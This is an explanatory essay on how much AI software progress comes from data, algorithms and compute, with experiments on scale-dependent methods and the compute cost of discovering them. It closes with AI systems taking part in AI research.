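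Post-training has also mattered more lately. On Ho and colleagues' 2025 scale, frontier capability began to rise about twice as fast around April 2024, although their test for such changes gives many false alarms. The models that set new records after October 2024 were all reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. This takes more compute per answer, so part of the apparent reduction in training compute may be compute that moved from training to answering.

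### Data or algorithms

The records cannot show how much of the improvement came from better data and how much from better algorithms. This matters for head starts because someone can think of a new architecture a year early, whereas much of the improvement in data comes from spending more money on it, not from discovering an idea first.

Beren Millidge argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that better data accounts for most algorithmic progress. His best example is Qwen3, a 2025 model from the Chinese company Alibaba, which performs far better than Llama 2 despite a nearly identical architecture and training setup. Llama 2 was trained mostly on ordinary web pages, whereas Qwen3's training data included large amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions of the kind that benchmarks contain. Millidge also notes that Surge AI and Scale AI, which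 sell human-written training data, each take in around $1 billion a year. He says that he is arguing from experience and has no detailed evidence. To settle where the gain comes from, he suggests training old and new recipes on both old and new data with the same compute.

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, took one published model recipe and one public body of text for each year from 2019 to 2025. They trained models on combinations of the two, using up to 10^19 FLOP, a tiny amount by current standards, and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Newer data gave the same gain as 12× more compute, and newer recipes the same gain as 3.7× more.

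Patel and Han concluded that the two gains are mostly independent, but this is hard to reconcile with another of their figures. Independent gains of 12× and 3.7× should multiply to about 44×, but the newest recipe and newest data together improved on the oldest pair by only 1.57× a year, or 15× over six years. Either the gains overlap a good deal or the measurements are noisy, and Patel and Han warn about noise.

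The more important question is whether the result holds for large models. Patel and Han suspect that data quality matters less for large models, because they have more capacity to spare for poor text. They also think that compute efficiency understates the value of model research, much of which has gone into keeping very large training runs from breaking down. Such an improvement might be almost useless at 10^19 FLOP but essential for a run a million times larger. So the experiment supports Millidge for small models but doesn't settle the question for frontier models.

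Steven Byrnes breaks algorithmic progress down further in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026). He thinks improvements to the core learning algorithm since 2018, apart from the transformer, add up to less than 10×, or about 30 percent a year. Other work made it practical for models to read long texts, which he considers very important but cannot quantify. Gains from fitting training to particular chips have a ceiling, because nobody can use more than 100 percent of a chip. Better data made a large contribution of unknown size. Changes such as RLHF and long reasoning give models new abilities, which Byrnes doesn't think an efficiency figure describes well.

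Byrnes is skeptical of higher figures, including a guess of about 4× a year by Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, and suspects double counting. For example, a company might buy more chips, see the share of their capacity it can use drop from 60 to 40 percent, and then have its engineers bring it back to 60. Someone might record the recovery as a 1.5× software gain and also count all the new chips as compute growth, although the company has only gained chips and is no more efficient than before.

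Byrnes checked his account against nanochat, a small 2026 model that matches GPT-2 for about $73 of computing, compared with about $43,000 in 2019. He guesses that the 600-fold saving came from cheaper hardware (6×), learning algorithms (5×), fitting the software to the chips (2.5×) and data (8×). Algorithms and data together make 40×, or 1.7× a year over seven years. That is close to Patel and Han's 1.57×, but Byrnes chose his factors to fit the total and says he has no experience of training language models. Both figures describe small models and are well below the 3× to 10× a year that people infer from larger ones.

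### Compute and time rose together

Scale-dependent methods could explain that gap. Byrnes imagines that people switch to the transformer in 2018 and make no other software improvements until 2025. If the transformer's advantage over the older design is ten times greater at 2025 scale than at 2018 scale, the formula that Ho and colleagues used in 2024 would show an extra tenfold software gain, or 1.4× a year, even though nobody had improved the software in that period. The example is extreme, but results from Gundlach and colleagues (2025) suggest it is not far-fetched. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, they measured only a 7.9× gain at small scale and traced most of the gain at large scale to two changes.

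Such a gain needed both the idea and the compute, and the records can't be used to separate their contributions, because training runs grew in almost every year that researchers were also finding better methods. Frontier capability rose by 0.55 units a year. Under the 2025 formula, if compute grew 5× a year, it contributed k × ln 5, or 1.61k, and software contributed the remaining 0.55 − 1.61k, so the split depends on the value of k.

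| Assumed k | Yearly rise from compute | Yearly rise from software | Implied software progress a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 0.19 | 0.36 | 20× |
| 0.168 | 0.27 | 0.28 | 5× |
| 0.20 | 0.32 | 0.23 | 3× |
| 0.34 | 0.55 | 0 | 1× (none) |

Every row fits the trend equally well. Ho and colleagues could narrow the choice only because Meta had trained models of several sizes with the same recipe, in effect a small experiment on compute. Data on more models would not help much if their compute still rose steadily with release date.

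A period when training compute stayed flat while research continued would be far more informative, and there may have been something close to one recently. Anson Ho observes that capabilities improved in the year before his review without much growth in training compute, and he thinks better data is the likelier explanation. But the public figures mostly cover pretraining. Companies were expanding post-training at the same time, and outsiders don't know how much compute that took, so they can't tell whether the total stayed flat.

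## Experiments that test old and new methods at fixed compute

In the records, methods improved while compute grew, so their effects can't be separated. An experimenter can separate them by training an old design and a new one today on the same text, with as much compute as she chooses.

In an ablation, a researcher replaces one part of a current model with its older equivalent and measures how much more compute the altered model needs to reach the same loss. If it needs 1.4 times as much, the newer part has a compute-equivalent gain of 1.4× at that size. In a scaling experiment, she trains the old and new designs at many sizes and compares how quickly their loss falls as compute grows. If the newer design improves faster, its gain grows with compute, and a test on small models understates its gain in large ones.

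Finding such a design early may bring almost nothing forward, as with the invented idea that was worth only 1.2× at first.

### Swapping parts in a small Transformer

Gundlach and colleagues ran both kinds of experiment for *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. Their ablations used a Transformer with 3.6 million parameters, about a thirtieth as many as a small GPT-2. They measured how much compute each altered version needed to reach a loss of 5.3, the lowest loss that all of them could reach.

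Most parts mattered little. Changing where the network rescales the numbers passing through it gave a 1.87× gain, a newer way of representing word order gave 1.44×, and a newer activation function (the simple operation inside each artificial neuron) gave 1.17×. Three schedules for adjusting the size of the training steps were within 5 percent of each other. The Adam optimizer, a rule for updating the parameters, beat an older rule by 1.67×.

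These gains do not multiply when combined. Gundlach and colleagues built a "Retro" Transformer with four older parts at once. Multiplying the separate gains predicted that the modern version would need 3.55 times less compute, but it needed only 1.33 times less. They also compared the modern Transformer with a long short-term memory network (LSTM), an older design that reads text one word at a time and carries a memory forward. Multiplying predicted a gain of 21.7×, but the measured gain was 7.9×. They compare this to cars. A Model T engine would do worse in a modern car than in a Model T, so swapping engines would exaggerate how much engines have improved.

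Reverting the rescaling step alone made training take 1.87 times as much compute, but reverting all four parts made it take only 1.33 times as much. Taken literally, this means the other newer parts make a model worse until the rescaling step changes too, so someone who found them first would have discarded them. But the discrepancy may be noise. It disappears when Gundlach and colleagues compare individual training runs instead of fitted curves, and the combined gain is then 2.7×.

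### The Transformer's growing lead

For the scaling experiments, they trained Transformers with about 1.6 million to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with about 1.6 million to 20.5 million, all on the same collection of web text. They tuned the learning rate, the size of the training steps, separately for each design. Then they fitted a curve to the best results for each:

L − 1.9 = A / C^α

Here L is the loss, C is training compute and A is a constant. The 1.9 is an estimate of the loss that no model could remove, because text is partly unpredictable. The exponent α sets how quickly loss falls as compute grows. It was 0.093 for the modern Transformer, 0.089 for the Retro version and 0.067 for the LSTM.

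The two Transformers improve with compute at nearly the same rate, so the newer parts help about equally at every size. The LSTM improves more slowly. To match a Transformer, it needs compute proportional to the Transformer's compute raised to the power 0.093 / 0.067, or 1.39. The ratio of the LSTM's compute to the Transformer's therefore grows as the Transformer's compute to the power 0.39, or about 2.4 times for each tenfold increase.

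The experiments show part of the growth in the Transformer's lead over the LSTM. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a loss of 5.3, and 29 times as much to reach 4.4. Extending the curves to 2017 compute levels gives a lead of about 77×.

The original Transformer models provide a partial check on the 77× estimate. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) uses results from the 2017 paper that introduced the Transformer and compared it with older systems for translating English into French and German. The best older English-to-French system took 7.7 × 10^19 FLOP to train, and the smaller Transformer took 3.3 × 10^18. From this and a second comparison, Sanderson and colleagues estimate a gain of 20× to 50×. That is below 77× but not wildly different, and it comes from models that people trained at the time.

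### A rule that was nearly right for small models

The other change whose gain grows with scale is a better split of compute between model size and training text. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues advised developers with ten times more compute to use about 5.4 times more parameters and 1.9 times more text. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that the two should grow about equally, by roughly three times each, a rule people call Chinchilla scaling. Later researchers traced Kaplan's error to small test models, a fixed warmup period at the start of training and parameters left out of the count.

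Gundlach and colleagues calculated the gain from switching rules, without training any models for it. They assumed Hoffmann's published formula was correct and worked out how much compute the older rule would waste. By their equation, the gain is almost nothing at 10^19 FLOP, 1.2× at 10^20, 3.7× at 1.3 × 10^22 and about 18× at 10^24.

When the largest models took 10^19 FLOP to train, a researcher would have gained nothing for some time from finding the correction, and she might not have noticed it. Byrnes suggests that the correction came late because it made little difference until training runs became huge, and because testing it meant paying for many very large runs. On his account, people found it fairly soon after it began to matter. The calculated gain assumes that developers had been following Kaplan's rule, but Gundlach and colleagues concede that for many models, outsiders don't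 know whether they had.

### Adding up the gains

Their total for 2023, at a typical compute of 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, is 3,360×. This is the product of 352× from replacing the LSTM with a Transformer on Kaplan's rule, 3.7× from Chinchilla scaling, and 2.6× from everything whose gain they treat as constant. Measured in orders of magnitude, the Transformer makes up 72 percent of the total, and the Transformer and Chinchilla scaling together make up 88 percent.

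At the scale of the smallest experiments, by contrast, the measured gain is 7.9×. Adding published estimates of the gains from better data, better ways of splitting text into pieces, and mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each word, brings the total to about 76×.

The estimated total gain has changed between versions of the paper. A conference abstract of *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* gives 6,930× for the same period. The 21,400× that Forethought cites also comes from an earlier version and runs to 2025. MIT FutureTech, the laboratory behind the work, announced a version in which the two scale-dependent changes accounted for 91 percent of the gains at 2025 compute. Their share has stayed near 90 percent across versions, while the total for 2023 has changed by a factor of two, so the share deserves much more trust than the total.

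Even 3,360× is less than the 22,000× that Ho and colleagues inferred from past models. The remaining factor of 6.5 could come from better data, many small improvements or error in the extrapolation.

### Progress compared with what

When a method's efficiency gain grows with compute, the measured speed of software progress depends on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues give an example in which developers train the same mixture-of-experts Transformer every year with more compute and invent nothing after the first year. Its efficiency advantage grows by about 63 percent a year over an LSTM but stays at 2× over an ordinary Transformer, so about 63 percent a year and zero are both correct measures of software progress.

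A high rate measured against a design that everyone has abandoned therefore gives no assurance that today's models are about to improve.

A head start should be measured against whatever the field would otherwise have been using at the time. If the field would still have been using LSTMs, an early Transformer gives an advantage that grows every year until others find it. If the field would have had Transformers anyway, an early improvement to the activation function gives an advantage of about 1.17× at any scale, which ends when somebody else finds it.

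### How far to trust the extrapolation

The weakest step in the argument is the extrapolation from the experiments to the conclusion. The LSTM runs stopped below 10^17 FLOP, while the total is for 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, about five orders of magnitude higher. Epoch AI calls this extrapolation heroic. The review points out that the strength of scale dependence could itself vary with scale, so a curve fitted to tiny models might change shape at larger scales.

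Small errors in the exponents also change the total a lot over that distance. When Gundlach and colleagues made the gap between the Transformer's exponent and the LSTM's 25 percent smaller or larger, keeping the measured loss at 10^16 FLOP fixed, the total ranged from 485× to 35,860×. The two scale-dependent changes still accounted for most of the total. The gap is only 0.026, while other researchers' exponents for Transformers alone run from 0.092 to 0.154, although the highest comes from a study with different data and a different way of splitting text.

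The LSTM may also have been at a disadvantage, because researchers spent years learning how to scale Transformers, while Gundlach and colleagues found very little published work on scaling LSTMs. They tried to make the comparison fair by removing dropout, a standard LSTM setting that made results worse on large web datasets, and by checking that one layer beat two at every size. But better settings at larger sizes could narrow the gap, and nobody has searched for them thoroughly. Gundlach and colleagues note that people long thought an older optimizer was inherently worse than Adam for Transformers, until a study with the right settings found only a very small difference.

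Other omissions could push the estimate the opposite way. The experiments used passages of only 128 tokens (words or pieces of words), and some newer methods matter more for long texts. Gundlach and colleagues also treat the gain from mixture-of-experts models as a constant 2×. Forethought cites one study that puts the gain at 7× at 10^22 FLOP and another that puts it at 20× at 10^20 FLOP, and in both it grows with compute. These two figures are far apart, but if either is roughly right, the constant share of progress is smaller than the paper estimates.

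The study includes no experiments on data or post-training. This is an important omission because Patel and Han found a larger gain from newer data than from newer model recipes. The gains from data may also grow or shrink with scale. In Patel and Han's tests, OpenWebText, a 2019 collection of only about 9 billion tokens, beat the Pile, which is larger and more varied, but they expect the Pile to win in large enough runs. Forethought cites a paper claiming that filtering out poor text helps small training runs and hurts sufficiently large ones.

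Unlike the Transformer, some methods help most at small scale and lose their benefit as compute grows. Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, on the many changes that "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale." Finding one of these early might speed up today's models, but it wouldn't help reach later milestones, even if no rival ever found it.

### Tests at two sizes

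Sanderson and colleagues asked whether restrictions on chips could stop AI progress. They divided methods into compute-independent ones, which help about equally at all scales, and compute-dependent ones, which help little or do harm at small scales but help a lot at large ones. They used published results to estimate the gain from each method. The largest gains, including 7× to 11× for mixture-of-experts models, came from compute-dependent methods, while the typical compute-independent method gave about 1.7×.

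They then trained small versions of GPT-2, with about 50 million and 110 million parameters, for 50,000 steps each. For each method, they counted the steps needed to match the final loss of an unmodified model. If a method never reached that loss, they compared both models at the best loss the method reached.

| Method | What it changes | Gain at 50 million parameters | Gain at 110 million parameters |
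|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse attention | Each word looks back at only some earlier words | 0.52× | 0.96× |
| Multi-query attention | Saves memory when the model runs | 0.67× | 0.93× |
| FlashAttention | Uses the chip's memory better | 1.06× | 1.00× |
| Layer normalization | Rescales numbers inside the network | 1.84× | 1.42× |
| Rotary position encoding | Represents word order | 1.87× | 1.35× |
| The last three together | | 3.48× | 1.80× |

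Sanderson and colleagues read the table as confirming their division, and the pattern points that way. Sparse attention nearly halved the smaller model's efficiency but barely harmed the larger one. But neither compute-dependent method ever beat the unmodified model, so the experiment shows a handicap shrinking, and the idea that it later becomes an advantage is an extrapolation. The model sizes also differ by only about a factor of two.

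The compute-independent methods are a bigger difficulty. Their combined gain fell from 3.48× to 1.80×, so it was hardly independent of compute. One possible reason is that Sanderson and colleagues stopped every run after 50,000 steps, when the full-size model needs about 600,000 to finish. Such a test would overstate the benefit of a method that mostly speeds up early training. The safest reading is that these methods do help small models, but that the 3.48× gain shouldn't be assumed to hold for large ones.

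The individual gains nearly multiply here. At the smaller size, their product is 3.65×, and the measured combined gain is 3.48×. Gundlach and colleagues found a far bigger shortfall with different parts, so whether gains multiply seems to depend on which parts are combined.

FlashAttention barely changed the number of steps, but it cut the larger model's training time from 484 minutes to 320. The standard measure of software progress counts FLOP, so it would not capture any of this speedup, even though a laboratory paying for chips by the hour would save money.

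### A 1989 network with modern methods

Re-running an old system with new methods shows what people could have done at the time if they had known those methods. The network that Yann LeCun and colleagues built in 1989 to read handwritten zip codes is a good subject because it may be the earliest real-world use of a neural network trained end to end in the modern way. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher, rebuilt it 33 years later in current software. His *Deep Neural Nets* describes the original as having about 1,000 neurons and learning from 7,291 small grayscale images.

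He then added modern techniques, including the Adam optimizer, dropout and altered copies of the training images. According to a Chinese digest of his post, *深度神经网络* ("Deep Neural Networks"), these cut the test error by 60 percent. The teaching notebooks in Chameleon's *Reproducing "Deep Neural Nets"* repeat the exercise with changes that don't affect how long the network takes to run.

So a researcher who had somehow known these techniques in 1989 could have built a much better zip code reader on the hardware of the time, though converting the lower error rate into a factor of compute would require a scaling curve. She could not have built anything like a language model. According to the digest, datasets and models have grown about 100 million-fold since then, while training the original network has become about 3,000 times faster.

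### A contest on fixed hardware

The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest, may be the most direct test of progress without more compute. Contestants try to train a GPT-2-size model to a fixed loss in the least time on eight Nvidia H100 chips. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (2025), a peer-reviewed project, turned 19 of the contest's records into tasks for AI agents.

In early 2024, Karpathy's starting code took the equivalent of 45 minutes. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* reports that contestants had cut this to 3 minutes by January 2025. The record stayed near 3 minutes until July, then fell to 2 minutes 20 seconds over three months. METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI systems, puts the total speed-up by 2026 at 31×.

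That is a lot of progress with no new chips, and it is evidence against the premise that better methods soon stop helping when compute is fixed. It also exceeds anything Gundlach and colleagues measured at small scale, partly because contestants used methods the paper did not test, such as the Muon optimizer.

The result is less dramatic in METR's breakdown, which attributes 6.7× to ideas that contestants imported from elsewhere, 3.0× to ideas they adapted, and 1.6× to ideas they invented. Invention accounts for about 14 percent of the total gain, measured in orders of magnitude. The imported ideas came from a field whose compute was growing quickly throughout, so we can't tell from the contest how many of them people would have found on fixed hardware.

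Byrnes thinks that fitting a program to its hardware can give a gain of perhaps 20× if the first version is careless. Contestants once gained 9 percent just by updating a software library. But *measuring the dark energy of ai progress* suggests that better use of the chips explains only a small part of the fall in record training times. It used the AI systems Claude and Codex to estimate the FLOP in each record run, and the estimates fell about as fast as the training time. If those estimates are sound, most of the speed-up is software progress in the ordinary sense.

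### What growing gains do to a head start

Suppose a new design only matches the old one at today's scale, but its advantage then grows at the rate fitted for the Transformer, 2.4× for every tenfold increase in compute. Suppose also that training compute grows 4× a year and nothing else improves. The last column gives the time compute growth alone would take to produce the same gain.

| Years after discovery | Training compute | Gain over the old design | Time the gain is worth |
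|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1× | 1× | 0 |
| 1 | 4× | 1.7× | 5 months |
| 2 | 16× | 2.9× | 9 months |
| 3 | 64× | 5.0× | 14 months |
| 5 | 1,024× | 15× | 23 months |

If others would have found the design a year later, the discovery brings milestones forward by at most about 3.4 months, and the effect is gone after that year. A design worth a constant 2× would have brought some milestones forward by six months. The gain is smaller for a scale-dependent method because its finder has it alone only during the year when it is worth least.

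The outcome would be quite different if nobody else had found the design by year five, because the field would then be training models that the design would have made possible about 17 months earlier. Later milestones depend on whether anyone knows the method when the compute arrives, and it makes little difference whether they have known it for one year or five. The 352× estimate, which is an uncertain extrapolation, implies that a field still using LSTMs in 2023 would have been about four years of compute growth behind.

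Forethought argues that such long gaps are unlikely, because more compute makes these methods easier to recognize. Even a badly built Transformer would beat an LSTM by perhaps 100× today instead of 1,000×, and nobody could miss a gain that large. If this is right, head starts tend to end around the time they would become valuable. The argument depends on somebody trying the method, though. A big gain helps people recognize a Transformer once they have built one, but it helps them less in thinking of it.

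The Transformer doesn't fit the table well, because it was ahead even in the smallest experiments. Dividing its measured 7.9× gain by the 1.33× from newer parts leaves about 6×, equal to 15 months of compute growth at 4× a year. So a Transformer found much earlier would have helped immediately, if its finder could have tuned it as well as people can now. Even this is uncertain, because Sanderson and colleagues cite a study of speech models in which LSTMs were more efficient at small scale.

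Researchers who discover a method that does worse at small scale may not realize its value. Sparse attention needed about twice the compute in the 50-million-parameter test, so a lab that tried it only at that size would reasonably have dropped it. Sanderson and colleagues advise researchers who suspect that a method depends on scale to plan a larger test before giving up on it.

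## Whether finding new methods itself takes compute

Researchers who suspect that a method works only at large scale need enough chips to test it at that scale. If most methods are like this, the supply of chips limits how fast people discover methods as well as how much the methods are worth. A laboratory that found one idea early would still have to wait for hardware to test the next one, and so would rivals that had learned the first idea from it. If researchers can test most ideas with few chips, the hardware schedule limits discovery much less.

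### What published methods cost to develop

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) is the best catalog of the compute used to find new methods. Barnett, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organization, listed 36 methods used to pretrain two 2024 models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, from the Chinese company DeepSeek. For each method, he estimated the total FLOP used in the experiments of the paper that introduced it and the speed of the chips that ran them.

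The compute needed to develop a new method varies enormously. The experiments in the 2017 Transformer paper took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP in total, on one machine with eight chips. A single H100 running at a quarter of its top speed could repeat them in two days. In 2024, Meta researchers who trained models to predict several tokens at once used nearly 10,000 times as much compute. Nine of the 36 methods took almost no FLOP, mostly because they do the same arithmetic more efficiently, so a short test is enough. Some of those nine still needed thousands of chips for the test, because they are ways of spreading a model over that many chips.

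Leaving out those nine, the FLOP used per method grew about 2.5× a year, with a 95 percent interval of 1.9× to 3.4×. Chips' computation per dollar grew only about 1.3× a year, so researchers were also spending more money. But the largest training runs grew 4 to 5× a year, so the typical published method used a shrinking fraction of the compute in the largest run. If the trend lasts until 2028, the median method will take about 10^24 FLOP, which Barnett estimates is 10 to 100 times less than it took to train a frontier model in 2025.

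He asked whether a legal cap on compute would slow research into better methods. By his count, a cap at the compute used to train GPT-2 would have ruled out only about half the methods in the catalog, and so would a cap of eight H100s. He concludes that caps alone are unlikely to slow such research dramatically.

Eighteen of the 36 methods would have fit under a cap of 10^21 FLOP, but most of those are old. The methods divide by date as follows.

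| Year the method came out | Methods in the catalog | Methods under 10^21 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 2014–2019 | 10 | 7 |
| 2020–2023 | 18 | 11 |
| 2024 | 8 | 0 |

Of the eight methods from 2024, one took 2.8 × 10^21 FLOP and the others took at least 6.6 × 10^22 each. These figures may overstate how much compute recent ideas need, because researchers in 2024 had more chips and used them. Barnett expects that under a cap they would have run smaller tests and stopped the weak ones sooner.

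Other gaps in the catalog make new methods seem to take less compute to find than they do. The catalog leaves out failed experiments, most later tests at larger scale, and everything that companies such as OpenAI keep secret. It also can't include methods that nobody had enough compute to test, so it misses the ones that a compute shortage would keep people from finding.

### Most of the research budget goes to experiments

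AI companies spend a great deal on compute for experiments, which they should not need to do if published methods take little compute to test. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, against $1.8 billion on running models for its users. The $5 billion combines a reported $3 billion for training with $2 billion for research. Reports had put research at $1 billion, but with the cost spread over several years, which Epoch AI assumed to be two.

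It then estimated the cost of the final training runs that produced OpenAI's released models. For GPT-4.5, it assumed 40,000 to 100,000 H100s running for 90 to 165 days at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour, which works out to about $130 million at the low ends and $1.2 billion at the high ends. All the final runs together come to roughly $500 million, or a tenth of the $5 billion. The estimate is rough, and the spending figures come from investor documents that included a projected last quarter, but even $1.2 billion would be less than a quarter of the total.

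Two smaller Chinese companies later published their research spending when they sold shares to the public. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, found that final runs took 22.6 percent of this spending at MiniMax and 12.3 percent at Z.ai, compared with 9.6 percent at OpenAI. The rest paid for experiments at various sizes, synthetic data and unreleased models. Experiments leave chips idle more often than final runs do, so their share of the FLOP is probably lower than their share of the spending.

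Denain and Wu expected followers to spend relatively less on experiments, because the leaders have already shown them what works. MiniMax fits this expectation, but Z.ai does not. Without MiniMax's video models, the share of its spending outside experiments also falls to about 12 percent, so the figures give little support to the idea that followers can skip the experiments.

Barnett's numbers are compatible with these budgets because he counted only the compute used to find methods that worked, while the companies' budgets also cover failed attempts. The full total is what matters for a head start, because a rival that no longer has to search for an idea also saves the compute it would have used on its own failures.

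Budgets also give some evidence of how much each input matters. Cunningham and colleagues use a standard result from economics that if a company spends its money sensibly, an input's share of the budget equals the percentage by which output rises when that input rises by 1 percent. They cite an estimate that about a third of the cost of developing models went to researchers' pay. By that reckoning, 1 percent more researchers with the same chips would add about a third of 1 percent to research effort, so both researchers and chips currently contribute. The shares describe only small changes, though. If a company suddenly had ten times as many researchers, the extra ones might have to wait for chips.

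### Two estimates of the elasticity of substitution

Large changes depend on the elasticity of substitution, σ, for which Whitfill and Wu obtained two incompatible estimates. They collected 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, a period in which chips became much cheaper relative to researchers. If a company can easily replace researchers with compute, it should respond by buying far more compute per researcher. If it needs the two in fixed proportions, the ratio should hardly move. Their first equation is

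ln(K/L) = constant + σ ln(w/r)

where K is research compute, L is the number of staff, w is the wage and r is the price of compute. The slope came out at 2.58, which makes compute and researchers good substitutes.

The second version assumes that useful experiments have to be near the size of the largest model. The relevant input is then the number of such experiments a company can run, K/T, where T is its training compute. This adds a term, (1 − σ) ln T, to the equation, and the estimate of σ falls to −0.10. The model doesn't allow a negative σ, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ near zero would make researchers and experiments almost perfect complements.

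The two versions differ in whether they track the price of a FLOP or the price of a full-size experiment. Suppose that the price of a FLOP falls by a factor of 1.3 in a year while the largest model takes four times as many FLOP. A full-size experiment then costs about three times as much, even though compute is cheaper. Companies also spent a growing share of their money on compute, which means that they were replacing people with compute if it was getting cheaper, or that they couldn't do without experiments if those were getting more expensive.

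Whitfill and Wu see merits in both versions. The first has better data. But if it were correct, adding training compute to the equation should not have changed σ, and instead σ dropped to about zero.

The second version has a worse problem. No company publishes its research compute, so Whitfill and Wu assumed that it was one third of training compute at every company in every year. This fixes the number of full-size experiments, the input whose effect they wanted to measure. Training compute then appears on both sides of the second equation and cancels, so the estimate reflects only how staff numbers moved with relative prices. They acknowledge that it "could be badly wrong" if the ratio changed over time.

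The first estimate isn't stable. It falls to 1.49 with data from 2020 onward, and to 0.89 with a different way of calculating the price of compute. The paper describes these results as qualitatively similar, but that understates the difference, since the inputs are substitutes above 1 and complements below it. Even so, a value of 0.89 would be a weak constraint. With equal weights on the two inputs, unlimited researchers could raise research effort more than 250-fold on fixed compute.

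Barnett's growth rates suggest something between the two versions. If methods had to be tested near full size, the FLOP per method should have grown as fast as the largest training runs. It grew about 60 percent as fast, measured in orders of magnitude. This evidence is weak because researchers tend to use whatever chips they have, but it makes both extreme estimates of σ look unlikely.

### Laboratories with fewer chips

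DeepSeek shows that a laboratory can find new methods with limited hardware. United States export controls kept it from buying Nvidia's best chips, and it reported training DeepSeek-V3 on 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China. Denain and Wu note that the H800 has the same peak speed as the H100 but moves data more slowly.

DeepSeek developed five of the 17 methods that Barnett lists for DeepSeek-V3. One is a mixture-of-experts design, and another, multi-head latent attention, compresses what a model has to remember about earlier words. The published experiments for all five used about 5 × 10^23 FLOP in total. Running at a quarter of top speed, the 2,048 chips that trained DeepSeek-V3 could do that much computation in 12 days.

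So DeepSeek had fewer chips than OpenAI, but plenty for finding this kind of method. Its cluster was already about twice as fast as the hardware Barnett projects for the median new method in 2028. He infers that export controls are unlikely to slow research into new methods in rival countries, and DeepSeek's record supports this. The controls may still limit what a laboratory can do with the methods it finds.

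The shortage probably also affected what DeepSeek looked for. Its best-known methods save memory or arithmetic, and Barnett expects scarcity to push people toward ideas that need less compute to develop and use. Cunningham and colleagues make the same point in an appendix. They describe an extreme case in which capability equals min(A, T) × T, where A is the quality of the methods and T is training compute. Better methods then help only until A reaches T, after which capability rises only with more compute. But they add that the field may have found so many scale-dependent methods because it was scaling up. Researchers have had little reason to look for methods that make the most of small runs, and little chance to recognize scale-dependent methods without big runs. If chips stopped getting more plentiful, researchers might look for different kinds of methods and keep finding them.

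Twelve of DeepSeek's 17 methods came from elsewhere, which must have saved it a lot of searching, but in one case DeepSeek saved no testing. OpenAI researchers used 6.6 × 10^22 FLOP on experiments when they introduced a way of training models to fill in the middle of a text, and DeepSeek then used 8.6 × 10^22 FLOP to check the method for itself. If rivals habitually repeat published tests, an early discovery frees less of their compute than it seems to, and more of the head start washes out.

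Distillation from other companies' models could explain some of DeepSeek's success, but not architectures like multi-head latent attention. Denain and Wu cite a disclosure by Anthropic, which makes Claude, that MiniMax had extracted over 13 million exchanges with Claude, more than DeepSeek or Moonshot, another Chinese company. Training on such exchanges can improve a model's answers, but Claude's answers don't reveal how Claude works inside. Outsiders don't know how much of DeepSeek's performance came from copied answers, so its published methods are a better guide than its benchmark scores to what a laboratory can discover with few chips.

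Epoch AI thinks that the final training run for GPT-5, released in 2025, used less compute than the run for GPT-4.5, an earlier model. OpenAI was getting large gains from post-training, and scaling those methods up to a bigger run would have taken time that it probably felt it didn't have, with competitors close behind. But Epoch AI also thinks that GPT-5 probably took more compute to develop once experiments are included, because OpenAI's spending on research and development compute was on course to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025. GPT-5 is therefore evidence that a better model doesn't need a larger final run, but not that OpenAI could have found the better methods without a growing supply of chips.

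The supply of compute is still growing. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget. That figure covers all uses, and OpenAI has not published how much goes to experiments.

### If compute growth slows

Whitfill and colleagues used their equation, in which experiment compute alone drives software progress, to forecast how the time horizon would grow if chips became harder to get. The time horizon is METR's measure of the longest task an AI system can complete at a given success rate, with length measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. In the model, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of software, so the time horizon also grows half as fast.

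They checked one part of this on two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members share methods but differ in size. On a log-log plot, the time horizon rose with training compute in a nearly straight line, with some flattening among the largest models. They call this evidence limited, and it covers only the effect of compute when methods are fixed, not whether experiment compute drives the discovery of new methods.

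The forecast uses OpenAI's spending projections, in which growth slows from about 2028. With that slowdown, systems that complete one-month tasks half the time arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80 percent reliability, the delay for one-month tasks is seven years. Later milestones are delayed further because more of the progress toward them falls in the slow period. All these delays would be shorter if researchers could make up for some of the missing chips.

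A slowdown would also change what an early idea is worth. The table applies their equation to the earlier example of a 2× idea that nobody else would have found. Experiment and training compute both grow 4× a year in the first case and 2× a year in the second, and the other settings are the same as before.

| Years after discovery | Milestones come sooner by (compute grows 4× a year) | Milestones come sooner by (compute grows 2× a year) |
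|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.3 months | 6.7 months |
| 1 | 1.1 months | 4.1 months |
| 2 | 10 days | 2.3 months |
| 3 | 2 or 3 days | 5 weeks |

When compute grows slowly, the idea saves more time at first and its effect lasts longer. So in this model, head starts would matter more if chip supply stalled. This suggests that people who worry about speeding up AI shouldn't take comfort, as some do, from the prospect of an imminent chip shortage.

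### AI systems as researchers

AI companies have recently been adding research labor much faster than chips, which is something close to the experiment that Whitfill and Wu lacked. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* (2026) reports Anthropic's estimate that Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February. Claude "led" a task if it did most of the work from a general instruction while a person supervised. About 30,000 AI agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. Anthropic found no area in which Claude worked with no human involvement.

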